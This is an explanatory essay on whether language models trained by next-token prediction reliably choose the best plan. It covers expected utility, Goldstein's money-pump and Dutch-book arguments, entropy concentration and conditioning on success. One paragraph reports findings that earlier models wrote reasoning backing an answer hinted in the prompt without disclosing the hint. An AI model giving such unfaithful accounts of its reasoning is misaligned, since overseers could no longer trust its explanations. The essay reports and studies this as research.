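# Can next-token prediction reliably choose the best plan?

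## Choosing a plan and predicting a token

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. People now also use these models to make choices. A model reads a description of a situation, compares several courses of action, and recommends one or carries one out through other software. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy, economics and statistics, offers a standard for judging those recommendations. It uses a fixed calculation to find the best plan from the probability of each possible outcome and a number for how good that outcome would be.

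Once the probabilities and values are given, finding the best plan is a deduction, like adding up a bill. But developers first train a language model to predict how a piece of text continues, which is a different task. Perhaps nobody should assume, then, that the model will carry out the deduction reliably, however fluently it writes about plans. Whether it has the probabilities right is a separate question.

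### The calculation

A belief, in decision theory, is the probability that a decision-maker gives to a state of the world. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, by whatever standard the decision should serve. To get the expected utility of a plan, one multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of what the plan yields in that state, and adds up the results:

EU(plan) = Σ P(state) × U(plan, state)

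A decision rule turns beliefs and utilities into a choice. The usual rule is to take the plan with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a delivery firm has three plans for tomorrow, and the outcome of each depends on whether a mountain road is open. The firm believes with probability 0.7 that the road will be open.

| Plan | Utility if open | Utility if closed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
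| A | 100 | −50 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59 |

Plan C is the best choice under this rule, and further facts about roads or lorries could change that only by changing one of the numbers. Someone who accepts the probability, the six utilities and the rule but still picks A has made the same kind of mistake as getting a sum wrong. The choice does depend on the rule, since a firm that looked only at each plan's worst outcome would choose B, which never yields less than 40. Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate expected utility when the choice is itself evidence about the state of the world, but their dispute doesn't affect this case because the firm's plan doesn't cause the road to open or close.

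C has the highest weighted sum, even though A does better on an open road and B does better on a closed one. Choosing the plan that works best in the most likely future leads to A, whose weighted sum is 4 points lower.

The best plan is also sensitive to the probability that the road is open. If p is that probability, the expected utilities are 150p − 50 for A, 20p + 40 for B and 70p + 10 for C. C overtakes B at p = 0.6, and A overtakes C at p = 0.75. If the true probability is 0.7, C is the best plan, but a firm that deduces correctly will choose A if it believes the probability is 0.76 and B if it believes it is 0.59. A wrong choice can therefore come from a wrong belief or a wrong deduction, and the choice alone does not show which.

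*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing a plan from predicting a token with a simpler problem. There are two actions, ACT and HOLD. Acting when the event does not happen costs c₁, and holding when it does costs c₂. If the event has probability p, the expected cost is (1 − p)c₁ for acting and p·c₂ for holding. These are equal when p = c₁/(c₁ + c₂), so the best policy is to act when p is at or above that threshold and hold when it is below. In one example, a student may drop out, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 0.091. If a model estimates a 0.2 chance of dropout but recommends doing nothing, its recommendation is inconsistent with its estimate, whatever the student's real chance is.

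Agreement of this kind, among beliefs and between beliefs and choices, is called coherence, and it does not imply accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail. Their decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates of success, but they were poor because those estimates were too high. The failure was in the models' beliefs, so it does not support the doubt about deduction.

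Some people object to the word "belief" for a machine. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts an exchange about language models making medical decisions. When the speaker mentions the models' beliefs, a listener objects that it is not clear they have any. The speaker replies that it is not clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. Most experiments avoid this dispute by treating the probability a model states when asked as its belief. Evidence can count against that interpretation in a particular case, because *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the stated probabilities could not be the true beliefs of any rational agent.

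### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, puts the rate at roughly four tokens for every three words, and gives the example of "unwell", which splits into "un" and "well". One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the text so far and yields a probability for each token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) sets out:

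P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) calls this function the "bare-bones" model and points out that it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. A token probability is the model's estimate of how likely a token is to come next in a text. If the network gives "C" a probability of 0.6 after a question about the three plans, that does not mean that plan C has a 0.6 chance of being the best, or that the road has a 0.6 chance of being open.

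In the first stage of training, the model works through a huge collection of existing text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes the procedure, whose technical name is teacher forcing. At each position the model receives the true text up to that point, regardless of what it would have written itself, and has to predict the true next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to those true tokens. With the sign reversed, the sum is the training loss:

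loss = −Σ log P(true next token | text so far)

A model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Goldstein uses the example string "long explanations of AI are", with probabilities of 0.4 for "dull" and 0.3 each for "fascinating" and "irrelevant". If those are the real frequencies, a model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.09, using natural logarithms. A model that gives 0.8 to "dull" and 0.1 to each of the others has an average loss of 1.47, even though it gives the most common word a higher probability. When the next token is the name of a plan, the lowest loss likewise comes from matching how often writers named each plan after similar text. The loss does not measure what the plan would yield.

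Predicting text may still involve deduction, because some text contains it. A textbook might list the firm's probability and utilities and continue "the plan with the highest expected utility is Plan". To predict the next token well from numbers that were not in its training data, a model needs some way of working out that the answer is C. *Language and Thought* (2025) treats prediction as a kind of inference on roughly these grounds, but says that only some next-token prediction counts as inference. Training on text thus favours correct deduction where the writers deduced correctly, but it also favours their habitual mistakes.

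Decoding turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. Either way, the system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. The method affects reliability. If the network gives 0.9 to the right plan and 0.1 to a wrong one, greedy decoding picks the right plan every time, while sampling picks the wrong one about one time in ten.

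A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input to every later forward pass. For the delivery firm, the model could write down 55, 54 and 59, and then it would only have to compare three visible numbers. Without such steps, it has to produce its answer in a single forward pass. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on experiments with decision-making models in which further training had little effect without written reasoning. In the same experiments, allowing more tokens led to better decisions but required more computation. A wrong intermediate step also stays in the text, and the later steps build on it.

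Developers usually continue with post-training, which takes two main forms. The first is training on worked examples. In the study of small models described above, Yamin and colleagues wrote examples that joined a model's own stated belief to the action with the highest expected utility under that belief. This kind of training changes the text but still uses the next-token loss. The second form is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole responses, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a developer scores the choice of plan, the training objective includes the quality of the plan, which it did not in the first stage of training.

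The forum post *next token prediction is a misleading term* objects to the common description of language models mainly because of reinforcement learning. The complaint is fair but limited. "Next-token predictor" describes how the familiar chatbots produce text and the first stage of their training, but for most of them it leaves out the later training. Once a developer has rewarded some responses over others, the token probabilities no longer track how often people wrote something, so it is also unclear what is being "predicted". *Express Your Doubts* similarly argues that the choice of training and decoding methods affects how people can interpret a model's output.

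### Four readings of "reliably"

To say that a language model reliably chooses the best plan may mean any of the following:

- the model can compute the choice at all;
- it usually makes the right choice;
- it makes the right choice whatever the wording of the problem and the number of options;
- something guarantees that it makes the right choice.

Ability is the easiest to establish, because a few successes are enough if neither luck nor memory explains them. A model guessing among three plans would be right one time in three, but it would be right on ten new sets of numbers in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts. Studies of the network's inner workings can also provide evidence about ability, as can proofs about what a network of a given size can calculate. Showing that models lack the ability altogether would take an impossibility proof, or failure by many models under the most favourable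 conditions.

How often next-token prediction chooses the best plan depends on the model, the way it is asked and the set of problems, so it is not surprising that published results differ. The contract decisions above were consistent with expected-utility maximisation. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often gave accurate estimates of their uncertainty but then failed to use them, acting as though errors carried almost no penalty even when the penalties were severe.

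A model can choose well on average even if its choices depend on wording. To detect this, a tester has to change the presentation and keep the mathematics the same. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does this with three framings. One gives the model a threshold, such as 33%, above which it should act. Another states that a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive. The third offers a bet at 2:1. These are the same problem by the threshold formula, since 1/(1 + 2) is one third, so a decision-maker who maximises expected utility would act the same way in all three. Yamin and colleagues use eight framings for their two-action problems, including insurance, trading and a choice between a sure and an uncertain payment. Both studies offer only two actions, so the effect of adding options needs separate tests. For the delivery firm, a tester could add a Plan D that yields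 50 on an open road and 5 on a closed one. D is worse than C in both states, so adding it should not change which plan the model chooses.

Testing a model can never guarantee that it will always be right. A model that errs on 1% of problems still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right. A guarantee requires a proof about the system, and that proof fails for a model that samples from all its token probabilities, because the network's usual final step gives every token, including wrong ones, a probability above zero. Greedy decoding removes this obstacle by always choosing the most likely token, but that token may still be wrong.

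Someone who holds the doubt about deduction rejects an assumption without predicting how often models will fail. They could still accept that models can compute the best choice and usually do. The doubt matters most when one wrong choice has serious consequences and the problems take forms that no one tested.

### Where the doubt arose

Researchers were already testing language models on this question by about the spring of 2023, when an article in The Conversation described a study by its author and a student, Zhisheng Tang. They asked whether the models of the day were rational in the decision theorist's sense of choosing to maximise expected gain, and found that they often were not. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the study is limited evidence about today's models.

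In the same year, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini published a forum post about "language agents". A language agent consists of a language model, one or more files that list the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences, and a program that controls how the model uses them. The agent observes its environment, the model summarises the observations, the program adds the summary to the beliefs, and the model forms a plan from the beliefs and desires. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town in which each character has a written backstory and a growing record of memories. The model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a daily plan that it can revise in response to events. One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing the town.

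Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were arguing about safety. People can read an agent's goals and plans if they are in plain English, and can state a goal without translating it into a mathematical reward. But their proposal has the language model choose the plan. The stored beliefs are sentences, and no step in the loop as described multiplies a probability by a utility. For a robot that has to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, they expected the model to use common sense to "figure out an optimal plan". That is quite possibly right for Lego, but it is little reason to expect the model to pick the best of three plans whose expected utilities are 55, 54 and 59.

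Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did discuss a related worry. Earlier work had found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote reasoning in support of an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint, so an agent's model might write plans that do not reliably serve the goal. They replied that the prompts in a language agent would contain no such hints, and that their own attempt to reproduce the effect with GPT-4 had failed. Both replies concern biased prompts, so neither addresses a model that reads a neutral prompt and weighs the payoffs wrongly. They came closer to addressing this when they suggested, for another purpose, that a model such as GPT-4 could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger before the agent acts on it.

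The comments under the post were mostly about safety. One reader objected that reinforcement learning from human ratings evaluates a model's behaviour over much longer stretches than a single token, and could in effect teach the model that it is the basis of an agent. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained to act as an agent and then left to act on its own is a different system from the one they had proposed.

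*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a LessWrong post written when GPT-4 was new, argues that nothing in the first stage of training directly promotes achieving goals, so any rationality a language model displays is incidental. The model emulates rational behaviour found in its training text, and may at some point start emulating something else. For example, a model trained on records of chess games gets the same reward for guessing the next move whether the player who made it went on to win or lose. A footnote concedes that later stages of training may change this. In the comments, a reader replied that a model can also learn to predict people's results by any method that works, without copying the steps people write down, and that such reasoning might be much less brittle. The author agreed that failures become rarer as models improve, but saw no guarantee that they reach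 zero. The two disagree less about whether models usually succeed than about whether success can be guaranteed.

Different parts of a system can also handle prediction and choice. A comment on *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* outlines a design in which a model learns to predict the utility that follows each action, and a separate procedure then finds the action with the highest predicted utility. The model would supply the numbers in the last column of the firm's table, and the procedure would pick the largest.

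Goldstein himself later argued against the step that the 2023 proposal relied on. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* he argues that choosing an action for its value differs in structure from choosing the most likely description of an action, and that "probability cannot be forced into the shape of expected value". He contends that any system that turns word probabilities into output this way must make incoherent choices across separate conversations. Because he disputes that such a system can be guaranteed to choose rationally, a record of good decisions would not refute him, and a reply has to find fault with one of his premises.

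## Why the likeliest answer may not be the best plan

Goldstein argues that if someone asks one model several related questions in separate conversations, the answers will contradict one another in ways that a trader could exploit. He treats post-training as irrelevant, and his conclusion depends on two assumptions about the token probabilities.

### Meaning and spread

One assumption is that a model's token probabilities stay consistent when prompts ask about the same proposition in different words. A model that gives 0.4 to "yes" after "is A true?" should give 0.4 to "no" after "is A not true?", because both answers mean that A is true. Goldstein calls this semantic coherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests for much the same property, which it calls extensionality, meaning that an event's probability does not depend on the words used to describe it.

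Goldstein treats semantic coherence as a condition of ideal rationality but acknowledges that real models violate it. His example is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not identify the first woman to travel to space. GPT-4 made such errors much less often than GPT-3. In Asher and Bhar's *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), ChatGPT failed to treat some equivalent statements as equivalent, and a bookmaker could have profited from that failure alone.

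The other assumption is that the probabilities stay spread over several answers when the question concerns a likelihood or a preference. Combined with semantic coherence, this produces contradictions. If A and B cannot both be true and the model assigns 0.4 to each, it must assign 0.8 to "A or B". Under greedy decoding, the model then answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". Some philosophers would accept this, because they think a rational speaker may assert the most likely answer to each question, even when those answers cannot all be true. Their theory covers assertion and belief but does not justify incoherent action, so Goldstein next considers choices.

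### A cycle of preferences

Suppose we offer a model two of three actions, A, B and C, and ask which it would rather perform. The model assigns token probabilities as if it were unsure which of four preference orderings it has. The table shows the answer each ordering supports.

| Ordering | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B > C > A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
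| C > A > B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C > B > A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

Greedy decoding picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. (Goldstein's text at one point mistakenly gives the weights behind the choice between A and B as 0.8 and 0.2, but his table yields 0.6 and 0.4.) Each of the four orderings is consistent, and the cycle appears only when a majority of the probability decides each pair separately. Majority voting can produce the same cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking.

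A trader can make money from the cycle. Say the model holds A and will pay a dollar to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now holds A again but has lost three dollars, and the trader can start over. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces this "money pump" argument to work that Davidson and McKinsey co-wrote. Goldstein's trader asks, "Would you pay a small price to have A rather than B?" This prompt differs from the original, so the trades work only if the model answers both with the same probabilities.

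As Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*, cyclic preferences violate expected utility theory. The theory gives each plan a single number, so if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, C's cannot be higher than A's. A decision-maker unsure of the right ordering could, for example, score each plan 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, then average over the orderings. With the probabilities in the table, all three plans score exactly 1.0, so there would be no reason to pay for any of the swaps.

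A common objection to money-pump arguments is that an agent may lose because it does not know which trades are coming, even if its preferences are fine. A model in three separate conversations does lack this knowledge. But a program that calculated the same three expected utilities afresh each time would avoid the loss without remembering anything, so lack of memory does not fully explain the model's loss.

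### Bets that lose in every case

Goldstein's other main example is about prices for bets, and A and B are again incompatible. The model assigns each of three sets of probabilities some chance of being right. Each set is coherent, with the probability of "A or B" equal to the probability of A plus the probability of B.

| Hypothesis | Probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
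| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A user describes a casino to a model and asks at what price it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100 if A is true and nothing otherwise. In separate prompts, the user asks the same about B and about "A or B". Greedy decoding follows P1 for A and for B, because P2 and P3 disagree on those prices. P2 and P3 agree on the price for "A or B", where their combined probability of 0.6 exceeds P1's 0.4, so the model outputs $30.

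A bookmaker then sells the model a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and buys a bet on "A or B" from it for $30. The model has paid $70 and received $30, so it is down $40. If A or B happens, the model collects $100 on that bet and pays out $100 on the "A or B" bet. If neither happens, no bet pays. The model therefore loses $40 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

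A person with the same uncertainty could avoid this by averaging across the three hypotheses. The price for A would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21. The same calculation gives 25 for B and 46 for "A or B", and 21 + 25 = 46, so the three bets cancel out. A's probability is not 21% under any of the three hypotheses, so in this example the best price has no token probability, and neither greedy decoding nor sampling could produce it.

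A general objection to using Dutch books as a test of rationality is that no person or machine can meet the standard. *Logical Induction* (2016) explains that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the other party does not, so only a reasoner who knew all of logic would be safe. The objection has limited force here because the casino bets depend only on the simple rule that the probabilities of incompatible events add up.

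### Sums and averages

Goldstein explains both examples by a difference in structure between probability and expected value. For two incompatible possibilities X and Y:

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y)

V(X or Y) = [P(X) × V(X) + P(Y) × V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The probability that one of several mutually exclusive alternatives is true is the sum of their probabilities, but a plan's value across those alternatives is an average weighted by probability. In the delivery firm's problem, "the road is open or closed" has probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Plan C is worth 80 if the road is open and 10 if it is closed, so its value given "open or closed" is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59. Adding the two values would give 90, which is more than the plan is worth in either case. Goldstein notes that the philosopher David Lewis criticised confusing the way probabilities combine with the way values combine, in his work on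 whether desires could be a kind of belief.

An answer's probability depends on things unrelated to the value of the plan it names, such as whether the plan has other names. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to "Plan A", 0.3 to "Plan C" and 0.3 to "the third plan", which is another name for C. Greedy decoding picks A, although the probabilities of C's two names add up to 0.6. C's expected utility is 59 however many names it has.

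The probability that a plan turns out best also differs from its expected utility. Plan C has the highest expected utility but no chance of turning out best, because either A or B beats it whatever the state of the road.

So a token probability cannot itself be an expected utility, but it could still depend on expected utilities. A network could calculate expected utilities of 55, 54 and 59 for three plans and then give "C" a probability of 0.99. That probability would not have to average like an expected utility, as long as it went to the plan with the highest one.

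### Three ways out

Goldstein accepts one of three ways he considers that a model might escape his conclusion. His examples use separate conversations, but in a single conversation the earlier answers are part of the model's input. After answering "30%" for A and "40%" for B, a very capable model could assign all its probability to "70%" for "A or B". He agrees that the model's answers could then, in principle, be coherent. On this view, each conversation may create its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and the underlying model is not an agent.

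*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that asking one open model fourteen related questions in a single query, rather than in separate sessions, almost eliminated the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against its answers.

Prices that are coherent within a conversation can still depend on the order of the questions. In the casino example, starting with A leads to prices of 30 for A, 40 for B and 70 for "A or B". If the first question is about "A or B", greedy decoding gives 30, which rules out P1, and one of A and B is then priced at 10 and the other at 20. Both conversations are coherent, but neither gives the prices 21, 25 and 46. A bookmaker could buy the "A or B" bet for 30 in one conversation and sell it for 70 in the other.

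Another possible objection is that the network has coherent beliefs and utilities that its answers don't reflect. Researchers have looked for beliefs in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and in the network's internal activity. Goldstein replies that beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, whereas these internal probabilities lead directly to an output, with no step that takes value into account. He concedes that a network could in principle develop beliefs and utilities and use them to set its token probabilities, but says its answers to the casino prompt would still be incoherent.

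To illustrate this, he imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can only control its token probabilities, and claims that this person cannot avoid the Dutch book. But the person could put almost all the probability on 21 after the question about A, on 25 after the question about B, and on 46 after the question about "A or B". Only the assumption of spread rules this out, so this reply is no stronger than his case for that assumption.

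The last way to make the answers agree is to give up one of the two assumptions. For example, a model could ignore what "or" means. After answering no to A and no to B, each with probability 0.6, it could give "no" a probability of 1 for "A or B", where semantic coherence requires 0.2. But it would then predict text less well, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too, so Goldstein expects training to discourage this. He leaves open whether such a scheme could work for a whole language.

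Alternatively, the model could assign nearly all the probability to a single answer. Goldstein suggests that an earlier layer of the network might represent the uncertainty about P1, P2 and P3, and the output layer might then assign nearly all the probability to a figure derived from it, such as the average. The next-token predictor would then be doing the coherent calculation from the casino example internally. Goldstein grants that such a model "may be conceptually possible" but objects that training discourages it, which is a claim about training rather than a limit in principle.

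### How much certainty a model needs

If a model that uses greedy decoding gives one preference ordering more than half the probability, that ordering determines its answer to every pairwise question, so the answers cannot form a cycle. Goldstein gives the same threshold in a footnote for his betting example, where incoherence requires the most likely hypothesis to have a probability below 0.5. Above that threshold, the answers are coherent but may still be worse than the average.

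Cycles are harder to avoid when the model samples its answers, because it sometimes draws an unlikely one. With the 0.6 probabilities in the preference table, three independent draws form a cycle 28% of the time. If the model gives 0.99 to the answers that one ordering supports, this falls to about 1%. A trader who could keep repeating an offer might wait for the rare wrong answer, but many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Goldstein himself notes that ChatGPT samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches some threshold. If that threshold is 0.95, an answer with a probability of 0.99 is the only one left.

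He gives two reasons to expect training to prevent such concentration. One is regularisation, a set of methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. He says it penalises extreme predictions in language models. But a penalty can discourage complete certainty without pushing the best answer's probability below 0.5. Label smoothing, for instance, trains a model to give the true token a probability such as 0.9 instead of 1.

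Goldstein's other reason is that the training text itself varies, so intermediate probabilities predict it best. This is right for open-ended strings such as "long explanations of AI are", but other strings have only one sensible continuation. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when one token has all the probability. According to *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), entropy is typically high where many continuations are valid and low in more fixed roles such as syntax. Goldstein's own account of a single conversation relies on this, since he allows that a model could be certain of "70%" once the text contains the other two figures.

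The source of the training text matters too. Nottingham argues in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* that models' preferences are often "weak", meaning they appear as averages over many trials but flip when the context changes. In a comment, a reader attributes this to training on random text and small fragments of behaviour. The reader suggests that a model would probably become deterministic if its training data were complete sequences of actions by a rational agent who thinks in easily computed steps. This agrees with the mathematics of the training loss. If the same problem always led to the same choice, the model would minimise its loss by giving that choice a probability of 1.

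Post-training also concentrates probability on fewer continuations, although Goldstein considers post-training irrelevant. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) converts entropy into a "branching factor", roughly the number of equally likely continuations that would have the same entropy. Goldstein's example, in which "dull", "fascinating" and "irrelevant" have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, has a branching factor of about 3. Training models to be helpful and safe typically divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and in some cases reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 0.955 and 0.045.

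Reinforcement learning can concentrate the probabilities further. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes "entropy collapse", in which a few tokens take most of the probability, and attributes it mainly to the training signal from tokens in better-than-average responses. In one training run reported in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. In *UloRL* (2025), entropy fell in three models when researchers kept training on tokens in successful responses that already had probabilities above 0.99, and rose when they left those tokens out. On tasks with checkable answers, performance tends to improve as entropy falls. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports the fitted formula R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy.

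These figures are averages over tokens, and a long response made of fairly predictable tokens can still end in different answers on different runs, so evidence about final answers is more relevant. In Andrews and Sarkar's main model, 95% of the stated probabilities were identical across five runs. Dragonevskiy (*Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, 2026) measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and found them close to 0 or 1 on most questions. Neither model showed much of the spread that Goldstein expects. Such extreme confidence is not universal, since SmolLM3, another small model, was confident mainly when the answer was available to it.

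Both confident models had concentrated probabilities, but neither had semantic coherence, the property that Goldstein assumes for the sake of argument. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence they measured, and Qwen2.5-7B contradicted itself about mountain heights and river lengths when the wording or format of the question changed. Probabilities can also be concentrated on the wrong answer. *Revisiting Entropy* found that models with more severe entropy collapse had less accurate confidence.

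### Separate prompts and a single calculation

Dragonevskiy offers a simpler argument about separate prompts that does not assume semantic coherence. In the example, two groups of writers of equal size produce a body of text. One group says a claim is true, and the other says it is false. The first group writes 70% of its texts in a formal style, and the second writes 70% of its texts informally. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal prompt and 0.3 after an informal one. A trader can buy a bet on the claim at 0.3, sell it at 0.7, and keep 0.4 whether or not the claim is true.

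Style is evidence of who is writing, so using it helps the predictor predict text. But the style of a user's question is not evidence about the claim, so relying on it is a problem when someone uses the predictor as an adviser. More data or a larger network would not help, because the predictor already predicts text perfectly. This also casts doubt on Goldstein's expectation that training for accuracy will push models towards semantic coherence.

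Goldstein blames the architecture for the incoherence, while Dragonevskiy blames the training objective, which never compares a model's answers to the same question in two contexts. He tested this by adding a penalty for exploitable answers when training the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The average guaranteed profit from asking the same question in two formats was 0.041 per unit staked, compared with 0.116 for models trained without the penalty, and accuracy on facts was no lower. Results for the 7-billion-parameter model were less stable, and one of four runs lost its accuracy on facts. This is a single-author preprint about small models, but it shows incoherence falling while the architecture stays the same. Isaiah Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also treats language models' exposure to Dutch books and money pumps as something that intervention can change.

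Goldstein suggested that this flaw could be useful for AI safety, because people might be able to drain a dangerous AI system's resources by offering it money pumps, even if the system knew about the trick. Keeping conversations short would preserve the weakness. The plan depends on the incoherence being unavoidable, so it would be a poor safeguard against a model that had learned to give consistent, nearly certain answers.

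His later work is more cautious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein call models' instability across prompts "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that they have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible answers: each session may be a separate agent, or a stable goal such as pleasing the user may explain the varied outputs. They leave the question open and ask for more research on how stable the outputs are.

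These problems matter to a firm that consults a model in a new conversation every morning, because its decisions may conflict over a month even if each one looks sensible. A single choice among three plans cannot form a cycle, though it can still be wrong. The argument about spread gives little reason to expect an error when the prompt states the probability of an open road, lists the six utilities and asks for the plan with the highest expected utility. Such a prompt has one correct continuation, just as "70%" is the only correct continuation after "30%" and "40%". Whether the model names Plan C then depends on whether it can calculate the expected utilities of 55, 54 and 59 from the stated probability and utilities, inside the network or in written steps, before it answers.

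## Asking a predictor for a plan that succeeds

A predictor can name a plan without calculating any expected utilities. The user describes the situation, adds that things turned out well, and asks which plan the people involved had followed. This is called conditioning on success, because the prompt fixes the result and the model predicts the action that came before it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats all prompting as a kind of conditioning. In this view, a prompt restricts the model to worlds in which certain text exists, and the model predicts what would accompany that text.

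Bayes' rule gives the probability of each plan:

P(plan | success) = P(success | plan) × P(plan) / P(success)

The last term is the same for every plan, so the ranking depends on the product of the other two. The user wants to know P(success | plan), which is how often the plan works. But the ranking also depends on P(plan), which is how often people choose the plan in such situations and has no bearing on whether it is any good.

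### Common plans and lucky plans

Suppose people choose the usual plan 90% of the time and it succeeds half the time. A rarer plan, chosen 10% of the time, succeeds 90% of the time. Multiplying how often each plan is chosen by how often it succeeds gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the usual plan and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the rarer one, so after conditioning on success the usual plan is still five times as likely as the better one. Greedy decoding always picks the usual plan, and sampling picks the better one only one time in six.

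Sampling from the conditioned probabilities at least improves on copying people, raising the success rate from 54% to about 56.7%. Greedy decoding instead lowers it to 50%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate of a system that samples its actions. For a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of the plans' success rates divided by the square of their average. Here that is 0.0144/0.54², or about 5%.

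Conditioning on success helps very little when the plans are about equally likely to succeed. In Russo's example, two options succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the original policy picks each half the time. Conditioning changes those shares to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always taking the better option would give 0.505, so conditioning achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

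A developer can repeat the process by training the model to imitate its own successes, collecting new attempts and training again. In the example with the usual plan, each round of exact imitation multiplies the odds of the better plan by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Those odds start at one to nine, so the better plan becomes the more likely one after four rounds. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, is the special case in which the model makes fresh attempts after every small update. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the better plan more likely than the usual one even when a single prompt does not. But the method does not force the model to explore, so progress can stall if the better plan stops appearing among the attempts.

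When plans have payoffs of different sizes, rather than simply succeeding or failing, conditioning on a high payoff can favour the worse plan. Suppose one option pays 10 for certain, and a gamble pays 100 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 5 on average. If the user asks which option earned 100, the predictor gives the gamble a probability of 1, even if hardly anyone ever took it, because the other option never pays 100. The gamble's low average doesn't count against it, because the condition excludes the 95% of gambles that lost.

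This happens because conditioning changes what the predictor infers about the world as well as about the action. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow would strongly imply that it was there yesterday. Similarly, if the delivery firm's predictor is told that tomorrow's delivery earned 100, it can infer that the mountain road was open, but the firm has to choose without knowing this.

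Asking for less than 100 does not solve the firm's problem. The table shows how often each of the three plans meets a given target, assuming that all three are equally common in past records.

| Target | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | B and C |
| At least 20 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | B |
| At least 50 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | None |
| At least 70 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | A and C |
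| At least 90 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | A |

C has the highest expected utility, but no minimum target favours C alone. An exact target of 80 would, but the firm could choose that target only if it already knew the answer. Asking which plan people will call best in hindsight also fails, because C never turns out best.

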